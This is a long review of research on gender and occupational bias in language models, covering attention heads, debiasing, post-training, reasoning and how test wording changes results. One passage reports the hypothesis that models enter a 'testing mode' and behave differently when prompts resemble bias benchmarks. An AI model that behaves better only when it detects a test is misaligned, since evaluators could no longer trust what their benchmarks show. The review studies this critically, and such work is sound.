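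The results for token heads vary, and not all of them fit the description of a route spread over many heads. OLMo-2-1B lost 36 points when 72 token heads were removed, but it also lost 22 when 72 random heads were removed, so much of the loss may be general damage. In Qwen, removing a single head raised accuracy from 23 to 45 correct answers out of 50 (46 to 90 percent). That head was evidently pulling the model toward the wrong pronoun, even though the information needed for the right one was available. This is the study's most direct evidence that the sources compete within a single answer.

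The experiment doesn't test whether stereotypes use the concept route. In the printed example, the technician is "he", which matches the stereotype, so a head that raises the probability of "he" could be retrieving either the gender given in the text or the stereotype. Texts in which the technician is "she" would distinguish the two. If the same heads carried both, removing them should also weaken the model's default gender for the technician when the text gives no pronoun.

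### How a profession changes a name

A person's name in a text can also suggest a gender. An and colleagues studied how names and professions affect each other, using the gender direction they had found in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B. They took 470 first names, ranging from almost always male to almost always female in US records, and measured how far each model's representation of a name lay toward the female end of this direction. This single number predicted a name's usual gender almost as accurately as the full representation in Llama-3.1-8B (75.2 versus 75.5 percent), but clearly less accurately in Mistral-7B (67.8 versus 74.0 percent).

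An and colleagues tested the effect of a profession by giving the models a statement such as "[name] is a nurse", followed by a question about whether the person is male or female. As a baseline, they replaced the profession with "person". The name appears both before and after the profession, and because these models process text from left to right, the profession can affect only the second mention. Comparing the two mentions, they found that female-dominated professions generally moved the name further toward the female end than male-dominated ones did. The probability that the model answered "female" followed the same pattern.

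The answer changed less for strongly male or female names than for ambiguous ones, except in OLMo-7B. The profession may still shift the log-odds equally for both kinds of name, because the same shift changes a percentage less when it is near 0 or 100.

A name's gender can also influence which occupation the model infers. An and colleagues took real biographies from 28 occupations, removed names and gendered pronouns, and inserted each of the 470 names into the same 270 biographies per occupation. They then asked the model to name the occupation. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified dietitians more often with female names (a correlation of 0.68 between accuracy and how female the name is) and pastors more often with male names (−0.55). For one biography of a dietitian who specializes in sports nutrition, the model answered "personal trainer" when the name was Hunter and "dietitian" when it was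 Bonnie.

Since only the name changed, it must have caused the different answers. There is weaker evidence that the model's internal representation of the name's gender was responsible. Across occupations, the link between a name's internal gender and the probability of the occupation correlated with the bias in the model's predictions at 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The internal measure missed some biases, such as the one for nurses, and wrongly indicated others, such as one for physicians. An and colleagues also measured the gender direction without changing it. Patching only a name's position along that direction would show whether the models use it to choose an occupation.

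### A cause that leaves no correlation

In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the correlation between stereotypes and pronouns mostly disappeared once the text contained another person's pronoun. Yet Trinley and colleagues could still change answers in texts with such a pronoun by copying ("patching") a subspace for the stereotype. The two findings are compatible because the correlation measures whether answers follow the stereotype ratings across many sentences, while patching changes one thing within a single sentence.

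A strong cue can hide a stereotype even without pushing all the answers to one end of the scale, if its strength varies from sentence to sentence. Suppose that, across 279 sentences, the pull of the stereotype on the log-odds has a standard deviation of 0.3, and unrelated differences between the sentences have one of 1. The correlation between the stereotype and the log-odds is then

0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 0.29

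which is easy to detect with 279 sentences. Now add another person's pronoun, whose pull has a standard deviation of 3 and no connection to the stereotype:

0.3 ÷ √(0.3² + 1² + 3²) ≈ 0.09

This is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Still, the stereotype contributes exactly as much to each sentence as before, and changing "mechanic" to "nurse" would move the log-odds by the same amount.

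A default that is the same for every profession, such as OLMo-2-1B's "he", can change many answers, but it can't correlate with anything because it never varies.

It is still unknown whether any of this explains Kumar and colleagues' result. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appear in both the subspace search and their experiment, and Llama is the only model that kept a significant correlation. The texts also differ, since RUFF states the right pronoun and Kumar and colleagues' sentences don't. A direct test would copy the model's state at the word "nurse" into a sentence about a mechanic, once with no preceding text and once after a sentence that refers to the customer as "she". If the log-odds moved by the same amount both times, the customer's pronoun would only be masking the stereotype, not removing it.

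## Whether further training and reasoning weaken the link

A developer's attempt to make a model less biased may remove the stored association between "plumber" and men, or only hide it in the output, as another person's pronoun can. It may also leave the association unchanged and make the model follow stated pronouns more reliably. Suppose a model's log-odds of "she" are −2 for a plumber when the text gives no pronoun, and calling the plumber "her" adds 3. The shares in the table include only "he" and "she".

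| Change to the model | No pronoun given | After "her" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.0 (12% "she") | +1.0 (73% "she") |
| Remove the association | 0.0 (50%) | +3.0 (95%) |
| Hide it by mostly writing "they" when the text is silent | −2.0 (12%) | +1.0 (73%) |
| Strengthen the stated cue from 3 to 5 | −2.0 (12%) | +3.0 (95%) |
| Shrink all gender information to a fifth | −0.4 (40%) | +0.2 (55%) |

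As with the translation models, once the text says "her", a model that has lost the association can give the same answers as one that follows the pronoun more closely. If the association is only hidden, the model will do well on any test that rewards "they", but the association will return when the model has to pick a gender, as it usually does in Italian.

### Removal and its cost

The last row of the table shows the main danger of removal, which is that it weakens the model's use of gender information in the sentence along with the stereotype. When the sentence has no pronoun, the model is much closer to an even split than before. But in "The plumber said that her van had broken down and that ___ would be late", where "her" indicates the plumber's gender, the model's share of "she" falls from 73 to 55 percent.

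One of the first debiasing methods, published in 2016 for word embeddings, moved "nurse" to an equal distance from "he" and "she". This fixed the measurement it was designed to correct, but the association could still be detected in other ways. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that "nurse" still lay close to "receptionist" and other words with a female stereotype, and that a simple classifier could recover the old gender leanings from the vectors.

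Researchers then also began to measure how much debiasing harms a model's handling of stated gender. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (2022) tried to separate stereotypical from factual gender information inside a model, so that only the stereotypes would be filtered out. *DiFair* (2023) introduced a dataset that scores models on both, and reported that debiasing usually reduced bias but also weakened useful gender knowledge. Veloso and Schütze's neuron experiment in Llama-3.1-8B had the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to older models.

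A more recent method controls gender without trying to erase it. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B that respond mostly to masculine, feminine or gender-neutral sentences. They asked the models to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons for the other two. Many of these neurons were in the first few layers, where Vig and colleagues also found the strongest effects of profession words in GPT-2.

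Two annotators compared the rewritten sentences with those from the unmodified models. The share with the requested gender rose from 85 to 99 percent according to one annotator, and from 87 to 94 percent according to the other. One found that the sentences kept their meaning slightly more often than before, while the other found that this share fell from 93 to 86 percent.

Word counts changed much less. On the larger of the two datasets, Qwen's share of feminine words rose by 0.17 percentage points when feminine was the target, or about one extra feminine word in 590. Llama's rose by 0.89 points. With a neutral target, Llama's share of neutral words fell by 0.31 points. This matters because a developer might want neutral wording for a plumber of unknown gender.

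In the table's terms, this intervention strengthens a stated cue, though the cue is an instruction, not a pronoun. The researchers didn't test whether the model still defaults to a male plumber when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Their method might weaken that default, but better control over gendered wording isn't evidence that the default is gone.

### Post-training in OLMo 3

Most developers train the base model further on instructions, preferences and tasks rather than editing its neurons, and any effect on gender is largely a by-product. The older OLMo 7B wrote about more women after such training but kept much of its ranking of jobs by gender. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) follows its successor, OLMo 3 7B, through three stages of further training. The first two, training on example answers and then on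 preferences between answers, resemble the older model's. The third is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The researchers had the base model and the model from each stage of further training write 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations, without specifying a gender. A second model then labelled each main character's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage (a log-odds shift of 0.84), 2.77 times after the second (1.02) and 3.14 times after the third (1.14).

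A shift of 1.14 in log-odds would raise the share of women from 20 to 44 percent. Gadhia and colleagues report that the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted, so post-training mainly changed the overall share of women.

Nearly three quarters of the shift came with the first stage. Some of that jump may be due to the prompt, because the base model had a different kind, as in the older OLMo comparison. The two later increases are smaller but easier to interpret, because those versions all had the same kind of prompt.

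The fine-tuning examples don't explain the shift in any simple way. Feminine words outnumbered masculine ones by only 7.7 percent, and most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. But counts across two million examples could obscure a smaller group, such as stories, that affects storytelling more than the rest.

When the prompt gave a gender, the labelling model assigned the opposite one to 5.5 percent of the stories. That figure includes labelling mistakes and combines all four versions of OLMo, so it doesn't show whether training improved the use of stated gender. After every training stage, stories about men were more varied in content than those from the base model, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. Stories about women were only 0.27 standard deviations more varied after the first stage, and not significantly more varied after later stages. A character's gender can evidently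 still affect the content of a story when the model gets that gender right.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning might help with pronouns because the model can write down which pronoun goes with which person, and that text becomes part of the input for its final answer. A line such as "the accountant is 'her'" would repeat the stated cue right before the blank, after any distractors. But the model can also write "accountants are usually men", which would put the stereotype there instead.

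Gautam tested six pairs of models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a Qwen or Llama model and the same model after DeepSeek had trained it on about 800,000 outputs from its own reasoning model, R1. Three quarters of these outputs were worked solutions in mathematics, code and logic. The training therefore wasn't aimed at pronouns, and any improvement would have to carry over from other subjects.

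Three of the datasets, including WinoPron, test whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. The other three, including RUFF with no distractor and with one, test whether it can reuse a stated pronoun. Accuracy rose significantly on all six, with an average relative increase of 31 percent over the original models. It remained about 20 points lower for reusing pronouns than for identifying people. On tests with two people or two pronouns to choose from, most of the reasoning models did only slightly better than chance.

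It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning, because five of the six original models were not instruction-tuned. When asked for the missing word in "The educator had a meeting to discuss ___ grading policy", such a model may answer "the", "hers" or nothing useful, even if the text has called the educator "her". Gautam examined 720 answers by hand and found that incomplete and ambiguous ones had almost disappeared after the training. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer the question, which is an improvement but not the same as learning to follow the educator's pronoun.

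Llama-3.3-70B was the only model that was already instruction-tuned. It gained less than the others at working out whom a pronoun refers to, and it got worse on two of the three tests of reusing a pronoun, including RUFF without distractors. Gautam also compared the Qwen models with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning helped more with reusing pronouns, and DeepSeek's training helped more with working out whom they refer to. So the evidence that reasoning itself helps is fairly good for that second task but weak for pronoun fidelity.

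Of the 116 sampled answers that became correct, 78 percent followed a plausible chain of reasoning. These chains sometimes relied on gender stereotypes about names and occupations, which can produce the right answer when the person fits the stereotype but would produce the wrong one for a female plumber. Reasoning about newer pronouns failed in stranger ways. One chain about a man whose pronouns were "co/co/cos" interpreted "co" as probably meaning a couple of people, but still reached the correct answer.

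Gautam's experiment tests how models use stated cues. It does not measure which gender they assume by default before and after training, so the reasoning models could associate plumbers with men just as strongly.

### Prompting for reasoning

An ordinary model will also write out steps if the prompt ends with "Let's think step by step", a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas training on worked solutions changes them and can teach a model to check an earlier step or abandon a wrong one. Prompting and training can have opposite effects on the same task. According to earlier work that Gautam cites, chain-of-thought prompting made ordinary models worse at reusing a stated pronoun, while the models DeepSeek had trained mostly improved.

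Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested the prompt on four sets of multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes, not only those about professions. Each question offers a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical one and some version of "cannot be determined", which is always correct. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer on two of the sets, without and with the prompt.

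| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% → 99.9% | 97% → 93% |
| QwQ (32B, trained to reason) | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% |

The prompt helped the two models that had the most room to improve and did little for the others, apart from QwQ's large drop on SocioEconomicQA. SocioEconomicQA is the only one of the four sets published after all five models had finished training, and the only one where the chains contained openly biased statements. Some chains on BBQ repeated passages from other BBQ questions word for word. Pearman and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorized the familiar tests. This seems likely, though SocioEconomicQA also covers a different subject.

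Answering "cannot be determined" is a way of hiding an association, like writing "they" for the plumber. On StereoSet, another of the four sets, QwQ gave this answer 64 percent of the time with or without the prompt. But among the remaining answers, the stereotyped share rose from about 67 to 85 percent, judging by the published bias scores. (Those scores must leave out the undecided answers, since Qwen2.5-32B reached the most extreme value on BBQ with almost no other answers to count.)

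Pearman and colleagues also examined the internals of the three Qwen-based models. The prompt made some attention heads spread attention more evenly between the stereotyped and anti-stereotypical words. Small classifiers could still predict from the models' internal states which kind of answer the models would give. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias is still encoded and that the prompt makes only a "superficial behavioral correction".

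The classifier result is weaker than it sounds. A model computes its answer from its internal states, so those states should predict the answer whether or not the model is biased. A better test would check whether the states still link "plumber" to men when the model answers "cannot be determined". The word "superficial" still fits, because the prompt doesn't change the weights and so can't have permanently deleted a stored association.

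### When reasoning reduces bias in the answers

Reasoning can still change answers a great deal. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, had models assign words to one of two groups, for instance career and family words to "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means every word followed the stereotype, and 0 means an even split. They averaged the score over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, none of them about particular professions.

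| Model | How reasoning was added | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | A different model | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Built-in setting | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Built-in setting | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Step-by-step prompt | 0.46 | 0.46 |

If words from both categories follow the stereotype equally often, Claude's score corresponds to a drop in that share from about 79 to 59 percent. The test of career and family words showed the second-largest effect of the 15 tests. The step-by-step prompt had no effect on Llama, which is consistent with the difference between prompting and training. But Gemini's built-in reasoning also had no significant effect, so training a model to reason is evidently not enough to weaken the link.

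Claude is the most informative case because both scores come from the same model, with reasoning on and off. The stereotype returns when reasoning is off, so the model still has the association and reasoning only keeps it out of the answers. The GPT comparison can't show this because o3 and GPT-4.1 differ in more than reasoning.

Apsel and Jones then tested words such as "cause", which is neutral in meaning but tends to occur near words for bad things, like damage and illness. Reasoning did not reduce these associations. If it made models rely less on word associations in general, it should have weakened these as well as social stereotypes. The difference suggests that models identify social stereotypes and avoid them when they reason, perhaps because of their safety training. A model might not do the same when it writes a story about a plumber, because nothing in that task resembles a test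 of bias.

### Frontier models

The most recent comparison of leading models concerns toys, hobbies and personality traits instead of professions. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 short sentences in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favorite doll or a Superman figure, and asked them to invent the writer's name, age and gender. The test used 20 pairs of sentences, three of which stated the gender as a control, and each model answered every sentence ten times.

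The table converts the published scores for six of the models into the share of writers who were girls, with non-binary writers counted as half.

| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.5% | 8.5% | 84.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 9.3% | 80.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.5% | 12.0% | 76.5 points |
| Qwen3.6 | 75.0% | 0.0% | 75.0 points |
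| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% | 1.3% | 67.6 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 84.2% | 39.1% | 45.1 points |

Bolzoni and Capraro count a model as biased on this task if it departs from the stereotype more often for one gender than for the other. By that standard, Grok, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 show no significant bias, and Mistral shows the clearest bias. But those three models change their guess about the child's gender the most when the toy changes, and Mistral changes its guess the least. The three count as unbiased because they follow both stereotypes about equally often. The control sentences make the differences slightly larger. The figures show that recent models still use gender associations heavily when the text leaves the gender open, but they don't measure error, because a doll is some evidence about a child's gender.

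*When LLMs Imagine People (2026)* examined characters invented by twelve models, including three from the GPT-5 family. All twelve shared some gendered patterns of occupation, but the severity varied. GPT-5 nano was as balanced between men and women as the much older GPT-4, while GPT-5 mini was clearly less balanced, so a newer model is not necessarily less stereotyped. Kazemi and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1, and the Basque translations by GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, also suggest that gender defaults depend on the task.

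In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that the model performs similarly to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity. This summary is too broad to distinguish between a model assuming a gender when none is stated and ignoring one that is.

None of these results comes from testing whether a frontier model that is given an anti-stereotypical pronoun still reuses the right pronoun after a second person is added. Trinley and colleagues' English results for that test include no models newer than 2025, so they give no error rate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, which may well make few errors.

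## What test wording changes and whether tests predict ordinary use

Most of the tests in this field give the model an instruction, such as to pick a pronoun or to guess a person's gender. Few people write to a chatbot like that, so the format itself might change the pronoun. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied two factors, which were whether the prompt contains an instruction and whether it mentions gender. One of their prompts has these versions:

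| Instruction | Gender mentioned | Prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | "There is a person with long hair." |
| Yes | No | The same sentence after "Complete the following description:" |
| Yes | Yes | The same, but the instruction adds "while inferring the described person's gender" |

The remaining combination used a word-association prompt, an unfinished sentence about "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind instead of "the word". All the prompts describe people by physical attributes, such as long hair or a moustache, and not by profession, so the results concern how gender tests work in general rather than associations with jobs.

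For each pair of prompts, Gao and Kreiss measured how much probability moved between "he", "she" and "they" by adding up the absolute changes in the three shares and halving the sum. If the shares go from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 40, 30 and 30 percent, the result is 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has moved from "he" to "they". Across six instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters, the average was mostly around 0.5, a very large shift. In most models, mentioning gender had more effect than adding an instruction. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which reacted little to the mention of gender.

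When the prompt looked more like a gender test, the language models used "they" more and "he" less, while "she" rose in some models and fell in others. A statistical model estimated that the shift for "she" was 0.11 higher than the shift for "he", and the shift for "they" was 0.25 higher than the shift for "he". If the three shifts sum to zero, as changes in shares must, "he" fell by about 12 percentage points, "they" rose by about 13, and "she" hardly changed on average. Only 1.5 percent of the answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so the models were not just delaying the guess.

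### A testing mode or ordinary sensitivity to context

Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have a "testing mode", a consistent change in behavior when a prompt resembles a benchmark. They explicitly don't claim that the models are aware of being tested. Published bias tests are probably in the training data, and developers train models to answer such questions fairly. A simpler explanation is that texts that discuss gender use "they" more often than other texts do, and the models reproduce this.

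The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because chatbots also receive instructions in ordinary use, and people also bring up gender when they ask for help with a novel or an essay. A testing mode should make "they" more common in responses to anything that looks like a bias test, while sensitivity to the topic should make it more common in responses to any prompt about gender, including a request for help with a novel. Requests like that would be easy to add to the experiment.

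Some of the prompts also differ in more than the two factors. In the printed multiple-choice prompts, the list of answers contains "He" and "She" but not "They" when the prompt doesn't mention gender, and "He" and "They" but not "She" when it does. If the experiment used these lists, part of the rise in "they" comes from offering it as an answer.

Gao and Kreiss ran a more direct test using an older benchmark, in which Flan-T5 models answer questions such as whether women or men prefer studying a subject. They reran it with the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of the questions. On one set of questions, the largest model's bias score fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and a smaller model's fell from 0.42 to −0.10, a slight lean against the stereotype.

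The answers also became less varied, so this may not show the models suppressing a stereotype. The entropy of the largest model's answers, which measures how evenly it uses the options, dropped from 0.96 to 0.35. With two possible answers and entropy in bits, that means the split went from about 62/38 to about 93/7. The model seems to have started giving nearly the same answer to every question, which brings a bias score close to zero, just as a translator who always uses the masculine has no gap between the two halves of WinoBias.

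### The same model under four prompting methods

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Döll, Döhring and Müller, 2024) shows how much the test format matters for professions. It tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long superseded, on 45 occupations. It used 20 sentences that suit any job, such as one about a worker who is complimented for being friendly. The models filled in a hidden pronoun, chose the more likely of two complete sentences, or continued a sentence that stopped just before the pronoun. In a fourth task, they listed first names for someone in the job.

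For each model and method, Döll and colleagues fitted a line that predicts the share of female answers from the share of women in the US workforce. The table gives the values on GPT-4o's lines for two jobs at the ends of the range.

| Method | Plumber (2.2% women) | Childcare worker (93.8% women) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in the hidden pronoun | 0% | 80% |
| Choose between two sentences | 69% | 99% |
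| Continue the sentence | 4% | 73% |
| List first names | 20% | 52% |

GPT-4o almost never makes a plumber a woman under one test method but usually does under another. The four models differ much less when they choose between two sentences, with values for plumbers ranging from 53 to 69 percent. Döll and colleagues conclude that the method had a greater effect than the choice of model.

The overall share of female answers changes a lot, but all 16 lines slope upward, so in every combination of model and method, jobs with more women tended to get more female answers. The slopes range from 0.33 to 0.99. They don't measure the models' probabilities, because the researchers set the temperature almost to zero. A job's share of female answers therefore mainly reflects in how many sentences the model preferred "she", even if only slightly.

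### Why shuffling the options is not enough

Döll and colleagues shuffled the order in which the prompts listed the pronouns, as most careful tests do. Kumar and colleagues found that, without context, the order of the two pronouns generally predicted a model's answer better than the stereotype did, so shuffling is necessary. It stops the order from favoring one gender across the whole test, but it doesn't remove the effect of order on individual answers.

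Suppose a model's default log-odds of "she" are −1 for some job, and listing either pronoun first adds 2 to its log-odds.

| | "She" listed first | "He" listed first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds of "she" | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Share of "she", temperature 1 | 73% | 5% | 39% |
| Share of "she", temperature near 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

If order had no effect, the shares would be 27 percent at a temperature of 1 and 0 percent near zero. With shuffling, the near-zero test makes the model look perfectly balanced. Averaging the log-odds gives the right default but requires access to the probabilities. A researcher who has only the answers should at least report the two orders separately.

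Gao and Kreiss found that the pronouns models chose changed more between prompts than the underlying probabilities did, since a small change in probability can flip a choice. Counting choices therefore tends to make a model look less stable than it is.

### Learner errors and the pull of the stereotype

Benchmarks are also written in flawless English. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this matters by adding typical mistakes of non-native writers to WinoBias sentences. The mistakes were in articles and other determiners, prepositions, verb forms and spelling. Their proportions came from collections of learners' writing, where mistakes usually affect 10 to 20 percent of words. Both sentences in a minimal pair had the same mistakes, and each model was given the two answer options in both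 orders.

One pair is about a carpenter who "stopped the housekeeper and helped him". When the sentence had no mistakes, Mistral 3.2 24B always correctly linked "him" to the housekeeper. When the sentence was garbled, the model chose the carpenter in 8 of 10 attempts, and one of its explanations was that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman. It was right every time when the sentence had the same mistakes but used "her", so the garbled sentence was still readable.

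The next table shows accuracy without mistakes and with mistakes in about 20 percent of the words.

| Model | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% → 85.7% | 59.8% → 53.9% | 29.2 → 31.8 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7% → 91.7% | 78.7% → 71.4% | 16.0 → 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% → 87.8% | 70.7% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.3% → 92.0% | 83.9% → 77.8% | 11.5 → 14.2 |
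| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.7% → 93.8% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 6.7 → 10.4 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that mistakes make the models rely more on stereotypes. The accounts in log-odds allow a rough check. Let g be the pull of the sentence toward the right person and s the pull of the stereotype. The log-odds of a correct answer are then g + s in pro-stereotypical sentences and g − s in anti-stereotypical ones. Converting the accuracies to log-odds and solving for the two pulls gives:

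| Model | Pull of the sentence (g) | Pull of the stereotype (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.24 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.82 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 2.10 → 1.66 | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.58 → 1.29 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.33 → 1.85 | 0.68 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.79 → 2.16 | 0.59 → 0.55 |

The mistakes reduced the sentence's influence by about a fifth in every model, while the stereotype's influence stayed about the same or fell slightly. These numbers are approximate because the calculation treats a whole test as one typical sentence. They suggest that the stereotype decided more cases because the sentence provided less evidence against it, not because the stereotype became stronger.

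Two other results fit this account. The types of mistake that hurt comprehension most, above all wrong prepositions, also increased bias most (a correlation of 0.76). And when the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to read garbled text, mistakes raised its WinoBias gap less than they did in a copy trained on clean text, even though the training examples contained no gendered words or WinoBias occupations. However, the mistakes were artificial, and nobody compared them with text that learners had written for a chatbot.

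### From one word to a whole story

If changing a few words can move a score this much, a short test may not predict much about longer tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (2024, expanded 2025) compares the two directly. Its short test measures the probabilities a model gives to male and female words after fragments such as "accountant is", for the 40 WinoBias occupations. In the long tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have one of these jobs, a profile of an imaginary user, or a simple paragraph for someone learning English. The pronouns in each text determine the character's gender.

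The comparison uses three scores. Here m and f are the shares of male and female results for a job, and each score is an average over the jobs:

- Neutrality is the size of m − f, ignoring the sign, so zero means an even split for every job.
- Skew is m − f with the sign, so it measures the overall lean.
- Stereotype is the share of results that fit the job's stereotype minus the share that contradict it.

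A model that treats everyone as a man scores 1 on neutrality, 1 on skew and 0 on stereotype. A model that always follows the stereotype also scores 1 on neutrality, but 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype.

Across nine models, none of the scores on the short test correlated significantly with its counterpart on the long tasks. Using the short test to choose the least biased model was no better than choosing at random. The paper's first version compared three sizes of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model was the least biased on all three short tests, but it came first in only two of the nine combinations of score and long task, while a model picked at random would be expected to come first in three. The long tasks didn't predict one another well either.

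These results are a good reason not to pick a model by its benchmark score, but they don't show that the two kinds of test are unrelated. With only nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate one. The short test is also unusually artificial, because "accountant is" is hardly ever followed by "he" or "boys", and the score depends on the ratio between the probabilities of very unlikely words. A test that uses a natural sentence with a blank might predict ordinary use better.

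The comparison also ranks models rather than professions. Two tests could rank GPT-4 and Llama 2 differently on bias and still both show that each model writes "she" more often for nurses than for mechanics. The storytelling study that found more women but the same stereotypes suggests that the ranking of professions is more stable than the ranking of models.

### Probabilities and written text

Subramonian and colleagues compared probability and generation tests on the same items, so the tests did not differ in subject matter. The items came from the RUFF, MISGENDERED and TANGO datasets, and all of them give a person's pronoun. A probability test checks whether the correct pronoun is the most probable one, and a generation test checks which pronouns the model writes. For six models, the two tests gave different results on 20.2 percent of the items.

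Agreement on four items in five sounds respectable, but it may mean very little. If a model passes each test 89 percent of the time and the passes are unrelated, the tests will disagree on

2 × 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 20 percent

of the items just by chance. Agreement was in fact near zero on MISGENDERED and moderate on TANGO. The researchers also collected 2,400 human judgments of the generated texts, which showed behavior that a choice among pronouns can't capture, such as repeating the occupation instead. They recommend choosing the kind of test that matches how people will use the model.

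Measures of bias other than misgendering also disagree. In *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Asgari, Wu and colleagues compared seven bias measures on eight models and found that even measures of the same general type often vary independently. A developer could therefore report an improvement on one measure when another shows no improvement.

Free text can also contain biases that a pronoun test doesn't measure. *Job Unfair* (Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues, 2025) tested how nine open models complete English and Italian sentences about people in hundreds of occupations. The English prompts stated the gender twice, as in "she is a finance manager and she is". Two annotators read 4,500 of the completions.

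Only 0.33 percent of completions got the gender wrong in English, compared with 36.6 percent in Italian. No completion in either language misgendered a man, and most of the errors treated the person as a man. The Italian prompts were one-third feminine, one-third masculine and one-third gender-neutral, so the 36.6 percent is not the error rate for women. The neutral prompts used forms such as "avvocat*" for "lawyer", which are rare in ordinary Italian. Even if the models had failed on every neutral prompt, those failures would account for only 33.3 of the 36.6 points, so the models must have misgendered at least 10 percent of the women, and possibly many more.

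Although the English completions almost never got the gender wrong, they still described men and women differently. Physical appearance came up in 4 percent of the completions about women, 1 percent of those about men and none of the neutral ones. In several base models, "mother" and "beautiful" were among the words most typical of completions about women. In the instruction-tuned versions, words like "dedication" and "pioneer" mostly replaced the family words.

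### Two readings of unstable scores

Researchers can interpret this instability in two ways. A model may have a stable disposition to link professions with genders, which each test measures with some noise from the wording, the order of the options and the choice of sentences. Or it may have no stable disposition, and each context produces its own bias. Kumar and colleagues lean toward the second interpretation because of their results on contextual sentence pairs, although uneven copying of a pronoun could also explain those results.

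Both readings predict that single prompts will disagree. They differ on what happens when a researcher averages over many. Suppose that scores from any two wordings correlate at only 0.2 across models. If the rest is noise, a standard result called the Spearman–Brown formula says that averages over two separate sets of 20 wordings should correlate at

20 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

and it shouldn't matter whether the wordings are stories or multiple-choice questions. If context produces the bias, averages within each kind of task will also settle down, but the average for stories may have little to do with the average for questions, however many prompts the researcher adds.

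Noise can hide a real relationship between two tests. If two dispositions correlate at 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.5 (meaning half of the variation in its scores is noise), the expected correlation between the scores is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Nine models would usually be too few to detect that. The null result for bedtime stories therefore fits both readings, particularly because the main comparison used one prompt for each long task, so it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of its wording.

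The differences between the four prompting methods are harder to attribute to noise. Each pronoun method averaged over the same 20 sentences, yet in one model the level for plumbers ranged from about 0 to 69 percent depending on the method. Adding more sentences would not close that gap. However, if context created all of the bias, there would be no reason to expect it to slope the same way in all 16 combinations or to be equally strong in clean and garbled sentences.

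A mixture fits better than either reading alone. The order of the professions seems fairly stable, at least in English, while the task largely determines the overall share of women and how much the profession matters. In log-odds terms:

log-odds of "she" = level set by the task + weight set by the task × association with the profession

If a task gave the association a weight near zero, the results would not show it, even though the model still had it. There is some evidence that the association itself is not stable. In German, the ranking of occupations by masculine and feminine errors changed with the grammatical case, but the test sentences changed too.

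### What an auditor could certify

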